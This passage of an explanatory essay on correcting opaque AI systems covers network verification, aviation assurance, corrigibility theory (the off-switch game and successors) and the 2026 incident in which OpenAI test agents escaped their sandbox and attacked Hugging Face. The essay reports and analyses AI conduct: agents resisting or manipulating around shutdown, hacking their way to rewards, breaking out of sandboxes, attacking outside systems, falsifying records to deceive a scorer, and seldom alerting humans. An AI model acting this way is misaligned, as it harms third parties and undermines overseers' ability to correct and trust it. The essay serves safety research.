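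A proof also does not make the network transparent in the sense the elimination view requires. Katz and colleagues consider large networks incomprehensible to humans, but they can prove that a network never gives a certain piece of advice even if they cannot explain how it chooses among the others. Verification is a third option besides understanding a system and correcting its errors, but it works only for properties that somebody can state precisely.

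Researchers have since made verification faster and extended it to other kinds of network. *Automated Repair of Neural Networks* (2022) describes Marabou, a successor to Reluplex that searches more efficiently, and a method that calculates upper and lower limits for each neuron, layer by layer. This method avoids considering each combination, but its limits may be too loose to prove a property that is true. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) adapts the approach to convolutional networks, which are often used for images. It still cites the ACAS Xu results as a sign of the technique's *potential* for real-world networks.

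Verifying a language model would be much harder. An ACAS Xu network has about 13,000 parameters and 300 neurons, while GPT-2 XL has about 1,000 times as many neurons. Verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. In the worst case, each additional neuron doubles the work.

Faster computers would not help anyone state the property to be proved. "The intruder is directly ahead" is a condition on a few numbers, but nobody can write "this mammogram shows a cancer" as a condition on millions of pixels. Researchers can instead prove that small changes to a particular input don't change the output. Katz and colleagues did this for several ACAS Xu inputs, in times ranging from one second to about four hours. Such proofs are useful, but a network that misses a cancer in one image and in all slightly altered versions of it would pass.

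### What aviation authorities ask for

Aviation's safety targets are too strict to establish by testing alone. According to Hobbs and colleagues, developers in commercial aviation must show that strict safety requirements hold for any failure more likely than one in a billion flight hours. Test flights would have to total about three billion hours without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below that threshold. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying day and night would need over 340 years to complete those hours.

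How much a backup helps in reaching the target depends on whether its failures are independent of the main controller's. If the main controller does something dangerous once in 10,000 hours and the backup fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed, independent failures would coincide once in a billion hours. But if 1% of the main controller's failures come from a faulty sensor that also misleads the backup, both fail at least once in a million hours, a thousand times as often. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that ordinary redundancy is vulnerable to such shared faults, which are common in systems that use machine learning. Using different algorithms or types of sensor reduces the problem.

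The standards body ASTM has published F3269, a standard for run-time assurance in unmanned aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues regard it as a possible near-term route to certifying advanced controllers. They say that run-time assurance should add to confidence in the main controller, and that some confidence in that controller is needed anyway.

The European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA, wants developers to make machine learning explainable to an appropriate degree, but it doesn't rely on explainability alone for safety. In its March 2024 guidance, EASA accepts that people may not always be able to open the "AI black box" and asks developers to reduce the remaining risk. It also asks them to record data so that others can monitor the system and investigate accidents.

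EASA compensates for the remaining uncertainty partly by limiting what it will approve. In aviation, each component has an assurance level based on how much harm its failure could do, and level A is the most demanding for aircraft. At first, EASA will not accept components based on supervised learning (training on labelled examples) at levels A or B. It also says nobody should reduce the assurance level of items within an AI component. This seems to limit how much credit a developer could claim for putting a verified backup behind a neural network. EASA intends to revisit these limits as it gains experience.

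EASA's newer proposals go further. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI, which it hopes will eventually allow AI in more areas of aviation. In June 2026 it released draft guidance covering reinforcement learning and operations where the human user may be absent (EASA 2026). Comments on the draft closed in August.

In a paper presented to aviation authorities in September, EASA (2026) asks for evidence in proportion to the risk and to how much people rely on the system. Developers have to define where the system may operate, test it in normal, abnormal and extreme conditions, and plan how to detect a decline in performance after deployment. EASA adds that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough, since the person's role has to be realistic. On the same principle as Sha's sorting example, it accepts that an AI tool that organisations use in their work may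 not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its outputs.

### Safe sets for open-ended tasks

Some AI researchers want similar guarantees for much more general systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes that such a system come with a quantitative safety guarantee built from three components. A *world model* describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable. A *verifier* provides a proof, or a comparable assurance such as a limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. In the drone example, the equations of flight are the world model, "do not cross the boundary" is the specification, and the argument about the safe set serves as the proof.

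One objection is that nobody has an adequate world model or safe set for open-ended tasks. An assistant that answers a company's emails affects the world through what people do after reading its replies, and no equation predicts that. It is also unclear what the backup would be. A drone's backup controller can make it circle, but no backup can unsend a message that reveals a trade secret. Even switching an agent off may be unsafe if it has moved only half of a hospital's records to a new database.

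*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* replies that the world model has to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, and that where those effects are uncertain, it should allow for more possibilities rather than fewer. This works well when the specification is narrow. Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices, and a small verified program blocks any payment that would take the day's total above €10,000. The world model needs to describe little more than the payment system. If nobody notices for three days that the agent is paying fraudsters, the company loses at most €30,000, however the agent works inside. The program can't prevent the fraud, but it limits the harm H in the expected-loss formula.

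The reply is much weaker when the specification is broad. Suppose we require that the email assistant never cause serious harm. A cautious world model would have to include the possibility that almost any message might lead some reader to do something terrible, so the only provably safe assistant would be one that sends nothing. A less cautious model would allow the assistant to send messages, but the guarantee would be only as good as the model's predictions about people. The drone's engineers faced the same trade-off between safety margins and usefulness, but they could calculate the margins.

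Progress since 2024 has been mostly on parts of the problem. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists guaranteed safety by design as a priority, but says that world models with formal guarantees "remain challenging to construct". It also describes research on turning what a network has learned into verified code, which would make it unnecessary to verify the network itself. This approach has a limit, which the paper illustrates with a physicist who could write down an algorithm for steering a rocket but not the one she uses to recognise her mother.

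*Synergistic Simplex* applies the Simplex idea to perception, where a learned system detects what is around a vehicle. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) cites work in which researchers trained world models with measurable error and used learned models to improve an agent's behaviour with safety guarantees. It presents a general agent that combines these results as a goal that has not yet been reached. An error measured under some conditions may not hold under others, and an agent with open-ended tasks will often meet new conditions.

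For now, the pattern carries over best where a simple program can check each output or where people can restore an earlier state. A company can let an opaque agent edit its database if the agent can't alter the backups and a tested procedure restores them. The safe set is then the states from which the company can still restore its data, and the switch has to block any action that would leave that set, such as deleting the backups. This doesn't protect confidentiality, because restoring a database doesn't retrieve information the agent has sent to someone else.

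Sha's requirement that the complex part not corrupt the simple part is also harder to meet for such an agent than for a flight controller. A flight controller outputs steering commands, which can't rewrite the switch. An agent that writes and runs programs might find a way to change the monitor, especially if both run on the same computer. Engineers can put the monitor on separate hardware and deny the agent access to it. If they can't rule out interference this way, the guarantee depends partly on the agent's motives.

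## The off-switch game: when an agent lets itself be corrected

Unlike an automated flight controller, an AI agent may have goals that being switched off would frustrate. If it can disable its off switch or talk people out of pressing it, they can correct its errors only as long as it lets them, so correction depends partly on the agent's incentives.

### Why an agent might resist correction

The usual definition of corrigibility comes from *Corrigibility*, by Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015). A corrigible agent does at least the following:

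- it tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off;
- it doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- it tends to repair safety measures that break, or at least reports the damage;
- it preserves their ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other agents.

An agent can resist correction without fearing death. Suppose it has a utility function, which scores outcomes, and always does whatever it expects to score highest. If it scores points only for fetching coffee, shutdown scores badly because an agent that is off fetches nothing. Changing its goal from coffee to tea also scores badly, even if the agent knows its programmers meant tea all along, because it judges the change by its current function, which counts only coffee.

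One remedy is to award the agent points for shutting down when someone presses the button. Soares and colleagues show that the size of the award matters a great deal. Suppose the agent expects 10 points from normal work and there is a 50% chance that its programmers will press the button. It can lower this chance to 10% by deceiving them or raise it to 90% by provoking them. Either action would reduce the points it expects from normal work by 1.

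| Points for shutting down | Expected score if honest | If it deceives them | If it provokes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 8.3 | 2.7 |
| 10 | 10 | 9.1 | 9.9 |
| 20 | 15 | 10.1 | 18.9 |

If the award is too low, the agent hides its faults. If it is too high, the agent may misbehave on purpose so that someone switches it off. At exactly 10 points, the agent gains nothing by influencing the decision. Researchers call this solution utility indifference. But an indifferent agent has no particular reason to keep the button working, or to make sure that the agents it builds have a button.

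Soares and colleagues also reject adding penalties for deception, because an agent that still gains by misleading its programmers would look for ways the penalty doesn't cover. They want an agent that has no incentive to deceive, but they did not find a utility function that met all their requirements.

### Deferring to someone who knows better

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models an agent that tries to do what is good for a human but is unsure what that is. The agent moves first. It can act without asking, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to stop it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) formalizes this as a game of incomplete information, in which the human knows what the action is worth but the agent doesn't.

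Suppose an office agent is considering whether to cancel a software subscription. Cancelling is worth +10 if nobody needs the software and −20 if somebody does. The agent thinks the chance that nobody needs it is q. Switching itself off is worth 0. The expected values are:

- acting alone: 10q − 20(1 − q) = 30q − 20;
- deferring to a manager who always decides correctly: 10q;
- deferring to a manager who makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the action is good or bad: 0.9 × 10q − 0.1 × 20(1 − q) = 11q − 2.

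At q = 0.6, acting alone yields −2, deferring to the perfect manager yields 6, and deferring to the fallible one yields 4.6. The agent does best by deferring, even to the fallible manager.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a perfectly rational human is never worse than the other options, and is strictly better if the agent thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The human will allow the action if it is good and stop it if it is bad, so the agent loses nothing by waiting and learns something about what she wants.

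If the human can make mistakes, the agent doesn't always defer. As the agent becomes more confident that its action is good, a growing share of the interventions it expects are mistakes. With the manager who errs 10% of the time, acting alone is better than deferring when 30q − 20 > 11q − 2, or when q exceeds 18/19 (about 0.947). When q is below 2/11 (about 0.182), the agent prefers to switch itself off, since the manager might wrongly approve a cancellation that is probably bad. The agent defers between these two values, and this range shrinks as the manager errs more often.

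| Manager's error rate | Agent switches itself off if q is below | Agent acts alone if q is above |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.020 | 0.995 |
| 10% | 0.182 | 0.947 |
| 30% | 0.462 | 0.824 |
| 50% | 0.667 | 0.667 |

At 50%, the manager might as well be tossing a coin, and the agent never gains by asking.

If the manager never stops a good action, the agent has no reason to bypass her, even if she lets most of the bad ones through. But if she catches every bad action and also stops 30% of the good ones, the agent prefers to act alone once q exceeds about 0.87. This incentive is awkward because we usually want an overseer to press the button when in doubt.

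Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also model a more realistic human, who makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake. They reach the same general conclusion, that an agent defers because it is uncertain about what the human wants and thinks she is reasonably good at choosing it. They don't regard deference as always desirable. They give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, where few parents would want the toddler to be able to switch the car off.

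Making the agent more uncertain than the evidence warrants strengthens its incentive to defer, but it also makes the agent less useful. For example, an office agent that asks about everything saves its manager little work. This loss of usefulness is greater when the agent has more actions to choose from.

In the model, the human's decision is also the agent's only source of information about what she wants. If the agent has other sources, deferring may no longer be best. The office agent could disable its off switch, read the company's emails to find out who uses the software, and then decide for itself.

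### An agent that is confidently wrong

Whether the agent defers depends on its own estimate of q, which may be wrong. Suppose the true chance that nobody needs the software is 0.6, but the agent puts it at 0.99. By its estimate, acting alone is worth 9.7 and deferring to the fallible manager only 8.89. Its overconfidence removes its reason to let the manager correct it, so it cancels without asking. On average, the company loses 2, when deferring would have gained it 4.6.

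*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programming mistake can have the same effect on an agent that is uncertain about human values. In CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, an agent learns what a human values while helping her. In Carey's example, the agent chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows the risky option's value, and the agent learns from her instructions. But there is a 10% chance that a sign error in the code makes the agent read −50 as +54.

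An agent with this error thinks the risky option is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the risky option whatever the human recommends. The error coincides with the bad outcome in 5% of cases, and the loss of 50 in those cases lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the remaining 95% can add at most 1.9, so the human loses on average whatever she does.

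Giving the agent the option to shut down doesn't help, because the faulty agent decides whether to obey. It is uncertain about which outcome will occur, but not about whether its code contains a sign error. It treats an instruction to stop as evidence only about things it is already uncertain about.

Carey then considers an agent that programmers have hard-coded to obey shutdown commands. The human can now get 0.9 on average by ordering the safe option and shutting the agent down if it does anything else. But if the faulty agent finds a way to avoid the situation where the command works, it does so, and the expected loss returns. Rewarding the agent for accepting shutdown causes the problems in the table above. Indifference works in his example if avoiding the button leaves the agent slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a tiny benefit, such as another use for the button's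 parts.

Carey thinks it is computationally intractable to make the agent uncertain about everything that might matter, including its own code. Programmers would use approximations instead, and these could contain mistakes of their own. He would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the program contains serious errors. This resembles the verified switch in run-time assurance, but it also requires that the agent have no incentive to remove, damage or ignore the module.

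Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had listed misspecified models for future work, so Carey's result limits their theorem without contradicting it. The result matters a lot for the tolerance view, because people want an off switch mainly for when something else has already gone wrong.

### Stronger guarantees and their assumptions

Later work tries to guarantee more. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a version of corrigibility that they call shutdown instructability. It has three conditions:

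- *Obedience*: the agent shuts down properly whenever the human requests it.
- *Vigilance*: the human requests shutdown whenever, given what she knows, letting the agent continue is worse than stopping it. The agent must not undermine this by, for example, deceiving her.
- *Caution*: shutting the agent down does no harm on average.

They prove that if all three hold, the human gets a non-negative result on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, she asks the agent to stop, and it does. Otherwise continuing is at least as good as stopping. So the result is at least as good as always stopping, and caution ensures that always stopping is not harmful. Without caution, an agent could make itself so indispensable that nobody would dare to switch it off.

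This definition concerns what the agent does, so we can test it without access to the agent's internals and without assuming that the agent has a utility function. That suits the tolerance view well. The definition also treats control as a property of an agent and a particular human together, so the same agent could be safe with an attentive user and unsafe with a careless one.

But the conditions are strict. Obedience and vigilance must hold with probability 1, and vigilance and caution depend on what is really good for the human. If programmers could specify that, they could tell the agent to pursue it and would have much less need for a shutdown button. Carey and Everitt suggest approximations, such as training agents to explain their plans or to prefer reversible actions, but leave open whether these are close enough. The definition also permits some manipulation. An agent could cure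 cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, provided the overall result was good enough for a vigilant human to let it continue.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives the agent five separate utility functions, or "heads", instead of a single reward. In order of priority, they reward waiting for the human's approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights prevent a lower priority from outweighing a higher one.

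For example, suppose the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and the task reward lies between −1 and 1. Waiting scores +1 on the first head and bypassing the human scores −1, so bypassing loses 20 points after weighting. The agent could gain at most 19 points in return: 12 for truthfulness, 5 for avoiding irreversible effects and 2 for the task. It therefore waits, however confident it is and however often the human errs. This removes the dependence on q that limits the original game.

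The proof covers agents whose heads are slightly wrong, as learned ones would be. In the one-step version, the chance of a safety failure is at most a constant times the sum of the planning error and four times the largest error in the total score. With the weights above, the constant is 3.2 if every irreversible action loses at least half a point on the fourth head before weighting. Even with perfect planning, the total score must never be wrong by more than about 0.0008 points to bring the bound below 1%. A low average error isn't enough for this one-step result. If the first head misclassifies one unusual way of bypassing the human as waiting, the 20-point penalty disappears in that case and the bound becomes too large to be useful.

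Larger weights would widen the safety margins, but they would also magnify mistakes in the heads. Nayebi accurately describes the remaining challenge as the ordinary machine-learning problem of "data coverage and generalization", but that problem is most of the difficulty in guaranteeing safety. Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent modified by an attacker will ever stop being corrigible, though people can check a limited number of steps. To prove that the agent benefits people, Nayebi assumes, as Carey and Everitt do, that a vigilant human is watching.

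Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, constructs a corrigible version of almost any goal. The method first gives the agent the option of refusing an update or a shutdown without penalty. The new goal scores each action by how well it would serve the old goal *if the agent refused*, whether or not it actually refuses, and adds a small bonus for accepting.

Suppose an agent gets 10 points for reaching a target, and there is a 50% chance that someone will ask it to shut down on the way. It could first disable the shutdown signal, which costs 1 point. With a bonus of 0.1, the scores are:

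| Plan | Old goal | New goal |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight there, refuse shutdown | 10 | 10 |
| Go straight there, accept shutdown | 5 | 10.1 |
| Disable the signal first, refuse shutdown | 9 | 9 |
| Disable the signal first, accept shutdown | 9 | 9.1 |

Under the old goal, the agent goes straight to the target and refuses to shut down. If it could not refuse, it would disable the shutdown signal. Under the new goal, it still goes straight to the target but accepts shutdown. It has no reason to provoke a shutdown, because it gets the bonus for being willing to shut down, whether or not anyone asks it to.

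Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that the agent performs as well as before until someone requests an update. The proof assumes that the old goal gives the agent no reason to preserve that goal for its own sake, that updates arrive through designated channels, and that disrupting these channels has at least some downside for the agent. The agent must also optimize only its immediate score, though that score includes a prediction of long-term results. An extended version covers any new agents that the agent creates, but requires a list of the actions that would create incorrigible ones.

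### Late corrections and settled goals

Even a perfectly corrigible agent may do serious damage before anyone corrects it, as Hudson acknowledges. The off-switch game largely avoids this problem because the agent announces its plan and waits. In practice, though, people often notice an error only when its effects appear. Suppose the manager in the subscription example always decides correctly, but can stop a bad cancellation only after half the harm is done. At q = 0.6, deferring is then worth 6 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 instead of 6. If she finds out only after all the harm is done, deferring is worth −2, the same as if the agent had never asked.

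In principle, Carey and Everitt's caution condition rules out an agent that does net harm before shutdown. But someone still has to show that a particular agent meets the condition, and its willingness to stop isn't evidence that it does. Corrigibility doesn't improve the agent's goal either. When Hudson gave language models programming tasks that they could pass only by cheating, they cheated in about 92% of cases, whether they had the original goal or the corrigible version.

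Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, raises a different worry, about agents whose goals are "settled", meaning that they see no corrective value in human intervention. Such an agent doesn't expect people to teach it anything about its goal or to catch its mistakes in pursuing it, so it thinks oversight can only get in its way.

In the subscription example, if the agent is certain that cancelling is right (q = 1), acting alone is worth 10. Deferring to the fallible manager is worth 9 on average, because there is a 10% chance that she wrongly vetoes the cancellation. Clark argues that an agent with any settled goal that takes time to achieve has some such reason to weaken human oversight, unless the goal itself requires human welfare.

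A goal of promoting human welfare rules out killing everyone, but Clark argues that it doesn't rule out manipulating the few people who can switch the agent off. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people oversee an agent that serves 8 billion. Manipulation that destroyed all of the overseers' welfare would reduce the total by only one eight-millionth. If escaping their control let the agent increase total welfare by a thousandth, the gain would be 8,000 times the loss. A goal that adds up everyone's welfare therefore gives overseers little protection.

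The argument depends on how the goal counts welfare. It fails if the goal forbids manipulation outright, or if everyone is worse off when their overseers lose real control. It also fails if the agent expects oversight to be useful. For example, an agent that is certain about its goal might know that it sometimes misreads company records, which gives it a reason to keep a manager who catches these mistakes. Even an agent with an incentive to weaken oversight may not do it, since every way of doing so may set back its goal more than it helps.

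Clark acknowledges that researchers dispute how common settled goals are. His paper is most useful as a warning against assuming that a good goal is enough. In both his paper and the off-switch game, an agent welcomes correction if it expects to learn something from it and otherwise treats it as a loss.

### From the theorem to the trained network

Most of these theorems are about how an agent will behave if it maximises a certain utility function. But developers of neural networks don't install a utility function, and a network rewarded according to Nayebi's five heads may not end up maximising them. Clark cites Turner, who proved well-known theorems about why optimal agents seek power, as warning that trained systems don't optimise reward. Hudson thinks training on a corrigible goal is still likely to produce corrigible behaviour, but grants that nobody can be certain what training changes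 inside a network.

If nobody has shown that an opaque network has a particular utility function, a theorem about that function gives us very little evidence about whether the network will accept correction. The theorem may be correct, but whether it applies to the network is a separate, empirical question. The same is true of the pessimistic results. Someone who proves that a coffee-maximising agent would resist shutdown hasn't shown that any existing network is such an agent.

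One way to close the gap would be to find the utility function inside the network, as the elimination view suggests. Current interpretability tools can't do this reliably for large models, and some networks may not have one. The alternative is to infer it from behaviour, but different motives can produce the same behaviour. An agent may defer because it is uncertain about what people want, or because it expects them to catch it if it doesn't. The two agents would look alike until the second saw a chance to act unobserved. Similarly, if the office agent deferred 1,000 times when its estimate of q was 0.9, this would be consistent with the theory, but also with the agent acting alone at 0.96.

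Carey and Everitt's definition avoids the need to identify the utility function, but testing whether an agent meets the definition is still a problem. Even if an agent obeyed 3,000 shutdown requests in a row, it might still disobey in up to about 0.1% of similar cases, and that limit may not apply when the agent has an unusually strong reason to resist. In tests, language models have sometimes acted to avoid shutdown, and how often they do so can depend heavily on the goals and instructions they receive.

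The theorems are still useful for deciding what to test. If the off-switch game roughly describes an agent, the agent should be most likely to bypass people when it is very confident, when they have recently stopped it by mistake, and when it can get the same information elsewhere. Testers could vary these conditions one at a time. A test in which a reliable overseer interrupts an unsure agent would probably make the agent look more corrigible than it is. Developers can also use the theorems to rule out designs that fail even under ideal conditions, such as a badly chosen reward for shutdown.

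This is one of the better arguments for the elimination view. If an agent could defeat the means of correcting it, a record of successful corrections is weaker evidence, because the agent may only have lacked a good opportunity to resist. Knowing something about its motives would then be very valuable, even if nobody understood the rest of the network.

The best reply from defenders of the tolerance view is that engineers can make correction depend less on the agent's motives, for example by putting the off switch on separate hardware, as with the monitor in run-time assurance. But engineers can't separate the agent as completely from the people who operate the switch, who often have to rely on what the agent tells them to decide whether to press it.

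## The agent break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents being tested by OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. Nobody had told them to, and OpenAI took more than a week to realise what they had done. The companies and outside researchers have published enough about the attack for us to measure how long a real failure went undetected, instead of assuming a figure.

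OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well models exploit security flaws. OpenAI had disabled some safeguards so that the results would show the models' full abilities, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents ran in a sandbox that was supposed to keep them off the internet. Most of them used a research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release.

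OpenAI later gave three outside researchers access to the agents' records. Two came from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had sent over 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of these agents joined the attack.

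### What the agents were after

ExploitGym gives each agent a program to break into and tells it which flaw to use. A secret string called a flag proves that the agent succeeded. Some of the tasks are probably impossible. In OpenAI's trials, 198 of the 898 tasks were never solved by any model. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

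The agents soon worked out how to produce the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scorer to read the record of their work and reject flags obtained this way, so they looked for a way to fool it. Many hoped to find information about the scorer at Hugging Face. OpenAI's scorer never read those records, and Wijk and colleagues think the agents could have got a perfect score by submitting the flags they already had.

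Hugging Face's investigators, who saw only the agents' actions, came to a somewhat different conclusion. They thought the agents were looking for benchmark materials and solutions, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that a later edit to the public account toned down the language about answer keys.

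Wijk and colleagues could also read the agents' written reasoning. They had AI agents classify the motives of 100 attackers that joined at the busiest time. Ninety-seven showed interest in the scorer, and 89 in solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Interest in the scorer was the main motive for about 60%, and interest in solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers did not have time to check these classifications carefully, but the reasoning seems to have revealed a motive that the actions alone did not make clear.

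### Who knew what, and when

The table combines OpenAI's report with Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and the findings of Wijk and colleagues.

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Around this date, an OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | OpenAI mentions no correction |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced it to ExploitGym agents | On-call staff advised that the test could continue |
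| 5 July | Responders found that agents had gained administrator control of a shared internal service | OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked known routes and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had detected the attack, which began on 11 July | It locked out the remaining agents |
| 16 July | – | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 17 July | OpenAI had learned of the disclosure | It asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
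| 19 July | A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, and they connected the two investigations |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI connected its models to the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials OpenAI had found, and Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked them. OpenAI announced its responsibility on 21 July. By then Hugging Face had reported the attack to the police, though its chief executive said he saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*).

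The agents first obtained internal data from Hugging Face early on 11 July. Hugging Face took two to three days to identify the attack and lock them out, and OpenAI took nine days to learn that its agents were responsible. Both companies were slower than the agents, which took less than 13 hours to go from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

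Hugging Face's lockout also came after most of the damage. A large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, had stopped running at about 01:30 on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues suspect that an outside process ended these runs but don't know what it was. It was lucky that the agents stopped, because a lag of two to three days might otherwise have allowed much more damage.

Still, Hugging Face's response is good evidence that people can identify an error without access to the system that made it. Hugging Face did not know which model the attackers used. It used AI to pick out suspicious security signals, then had AI agents analyse more than 17,000 recorded events, which took hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models blocked this analysis because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker, so Hugging Face ran an openly available model on its own computers.

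Hugging Face replaced credentials, rebuilt the affected machines and fixed the flaws the agents had used, but only OpenAI could stop the agents. ExploitGym tests were still running on 19 July, when agents gained control of parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure.

### Warnings that did not lead to correction

OpenAI had 46 days from 26 May until the attack, and two weeks from the June alert. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company missed several signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June, staff had identified what the agents were doing, so the failure that day was mainly one of correction (c in the expected-loss formula) rather than identification (d).

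Part of the difficulty was that different people had different information. The responders on 27 June had found that the agents were using a message board. But OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the board or appreciate the significance of agents communicating with one another. An organisation can have all the information it needs to correct an error while nobody with the authority to act knows enough to do so.

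The July repair addressed only part of the problem at best. OpenAI rebuilt the shared service early on 6 July, and agents were back on the internet less than 48 hours later. The repair had closed the routes that OpenAI knew about, but the agents were as inclined as before to look for others. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* says that the company initially understood even the attack on Hugging Face mainly as a security issue, and later came to see that the models had resorted to misaligned strategies on hard tasks. A developer who sees only a security issue will fix the sandbox without changing the training.

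The delay may also have made the agents' behaviour worse. OpenAI trained the research model while agents could use the unauthorised message board and internet access. When it later reviewed the training records, it found cases where agents had gained rewards by going outside their task. In one training run that contributed to the model, this kind of probing became more common over time. The expected-loss formula treats errors as separate events, so it understates the harm from a long detection lag during training, when one uncorrected error can make later ones more likely.

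Stopping the models took time too. By 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with that family of research models, and on 25 July it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. But developers can shut down only the versions they know about, and on 29 July OpenAI shut down another that it had only just identified.

### Other incidents and longer delays

On 18 June an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a web portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI learned of this in August, 44 to 74 days later. It told the Australian government on 10 September, 10 to 40 days after learning of it and 84 days after the event. Both delays matter because OpenAI could restrict the agent, while the government was better placed to check its own systems and warn anyone affected. Anthropic and Google have also disclosed incidents from their own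 tests months after they happened.

On 20 September another OpenAI agent escaped its sandbox during a training run and accessed an outside chatbot. The most detailed account comes from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed against OpenAI on 16 November, and no court has yet tested its claims. According to IBTimes UK, the complaint alleges that OpenAI detected the behaviour within minutes but that the run continued for two more hours before people intervened.

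| Incident | Detection lag | Who identified it | Was the harm reversible? | What people corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, 11–13 July | 2–3 days for Hugging Face, 9 days for OpenAI | Hugging Face | Access to systems, but not the copying of data | Hugging Face secured its systems, and OpenAI stopped the tests and shut down the models |
| Medicare, 18 June | 44–74 days for OpenAI, 84 days for the government | OpenAI told the government | Not for the files that the agent opened | OpenAI informed the government |
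| Training run, 20 September | Minutes, according to the complaint | OpenAI | Probably, unless the agent sent confidential data | OpenAI stopped the run and later paused other training |

The irreversible harm at Hugging Face was fairly limited. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, all apparently connected to ExploitGym or a similar test. They also downloaded four private code repositories. If the agents had targeted medical records, the same delay in detection could have allowed much more harm.

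After the September incident, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced systems. It also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, according to Financiarul's *Agenții OpenAI ar fi atacat Hugging Face*. Pausing a system, like rolling back a faulty update, doesn't require anyone to explain the errors. But the company loses everything useful the system would have done, so if it is under commercial pressure, it can't rely on a pause for long.

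Public reports may understate how often such incidents happen. California's complaint says that OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had made only 27 of them public. Not all of the 80-plus cases were successful attacks. If the numbers are right, the public knew of only about a third of the cases, and even the larger number leaves out incidents that nobody noticed.

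### What the written reasoning showed afterwards

Many of the agents recognised in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task. One continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Another refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. In a different case, an agent vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to a dataset because it considered this social engineering, which means manipulating people to get around security. But such restraint was rare. A search of the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none of them alerted anyone.

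These findings would have been very hard to infer from the agents' actions alone. An agent that attacks a company because it misunderstands its instructions might need clearer instructions, while one that understands them and attacks anyway needs different training or stronger restrictions.

The reasoning was also more trustworthy than some of the other evidence. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents falsified records of their actions, apparently as small tests of a way to deceive the scorer. They showed little sign of falsifying their reasoning, though Wijk and colleagues can't rule out subtler tampering. Reasoning can still mislead a monitor, so it is useful to compare it with the record of actions.

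None of this required anyone to understand the neural network. Wijk and colleagues worked mainly from messages and transcripts, and could not question the research model because OpenAI had restricted access to it. OpenAI traced the behaviour to training by reviewing old reasoning, actions and outputs. In posts republished by The Code, one of the investigators says they got a fairly good overall picture of the agents' reasoning, but expects such investigations to become harder.

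The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. If they averaged two million tokens, one person would need about 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was itself opaque and had taken part in the attack. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied.

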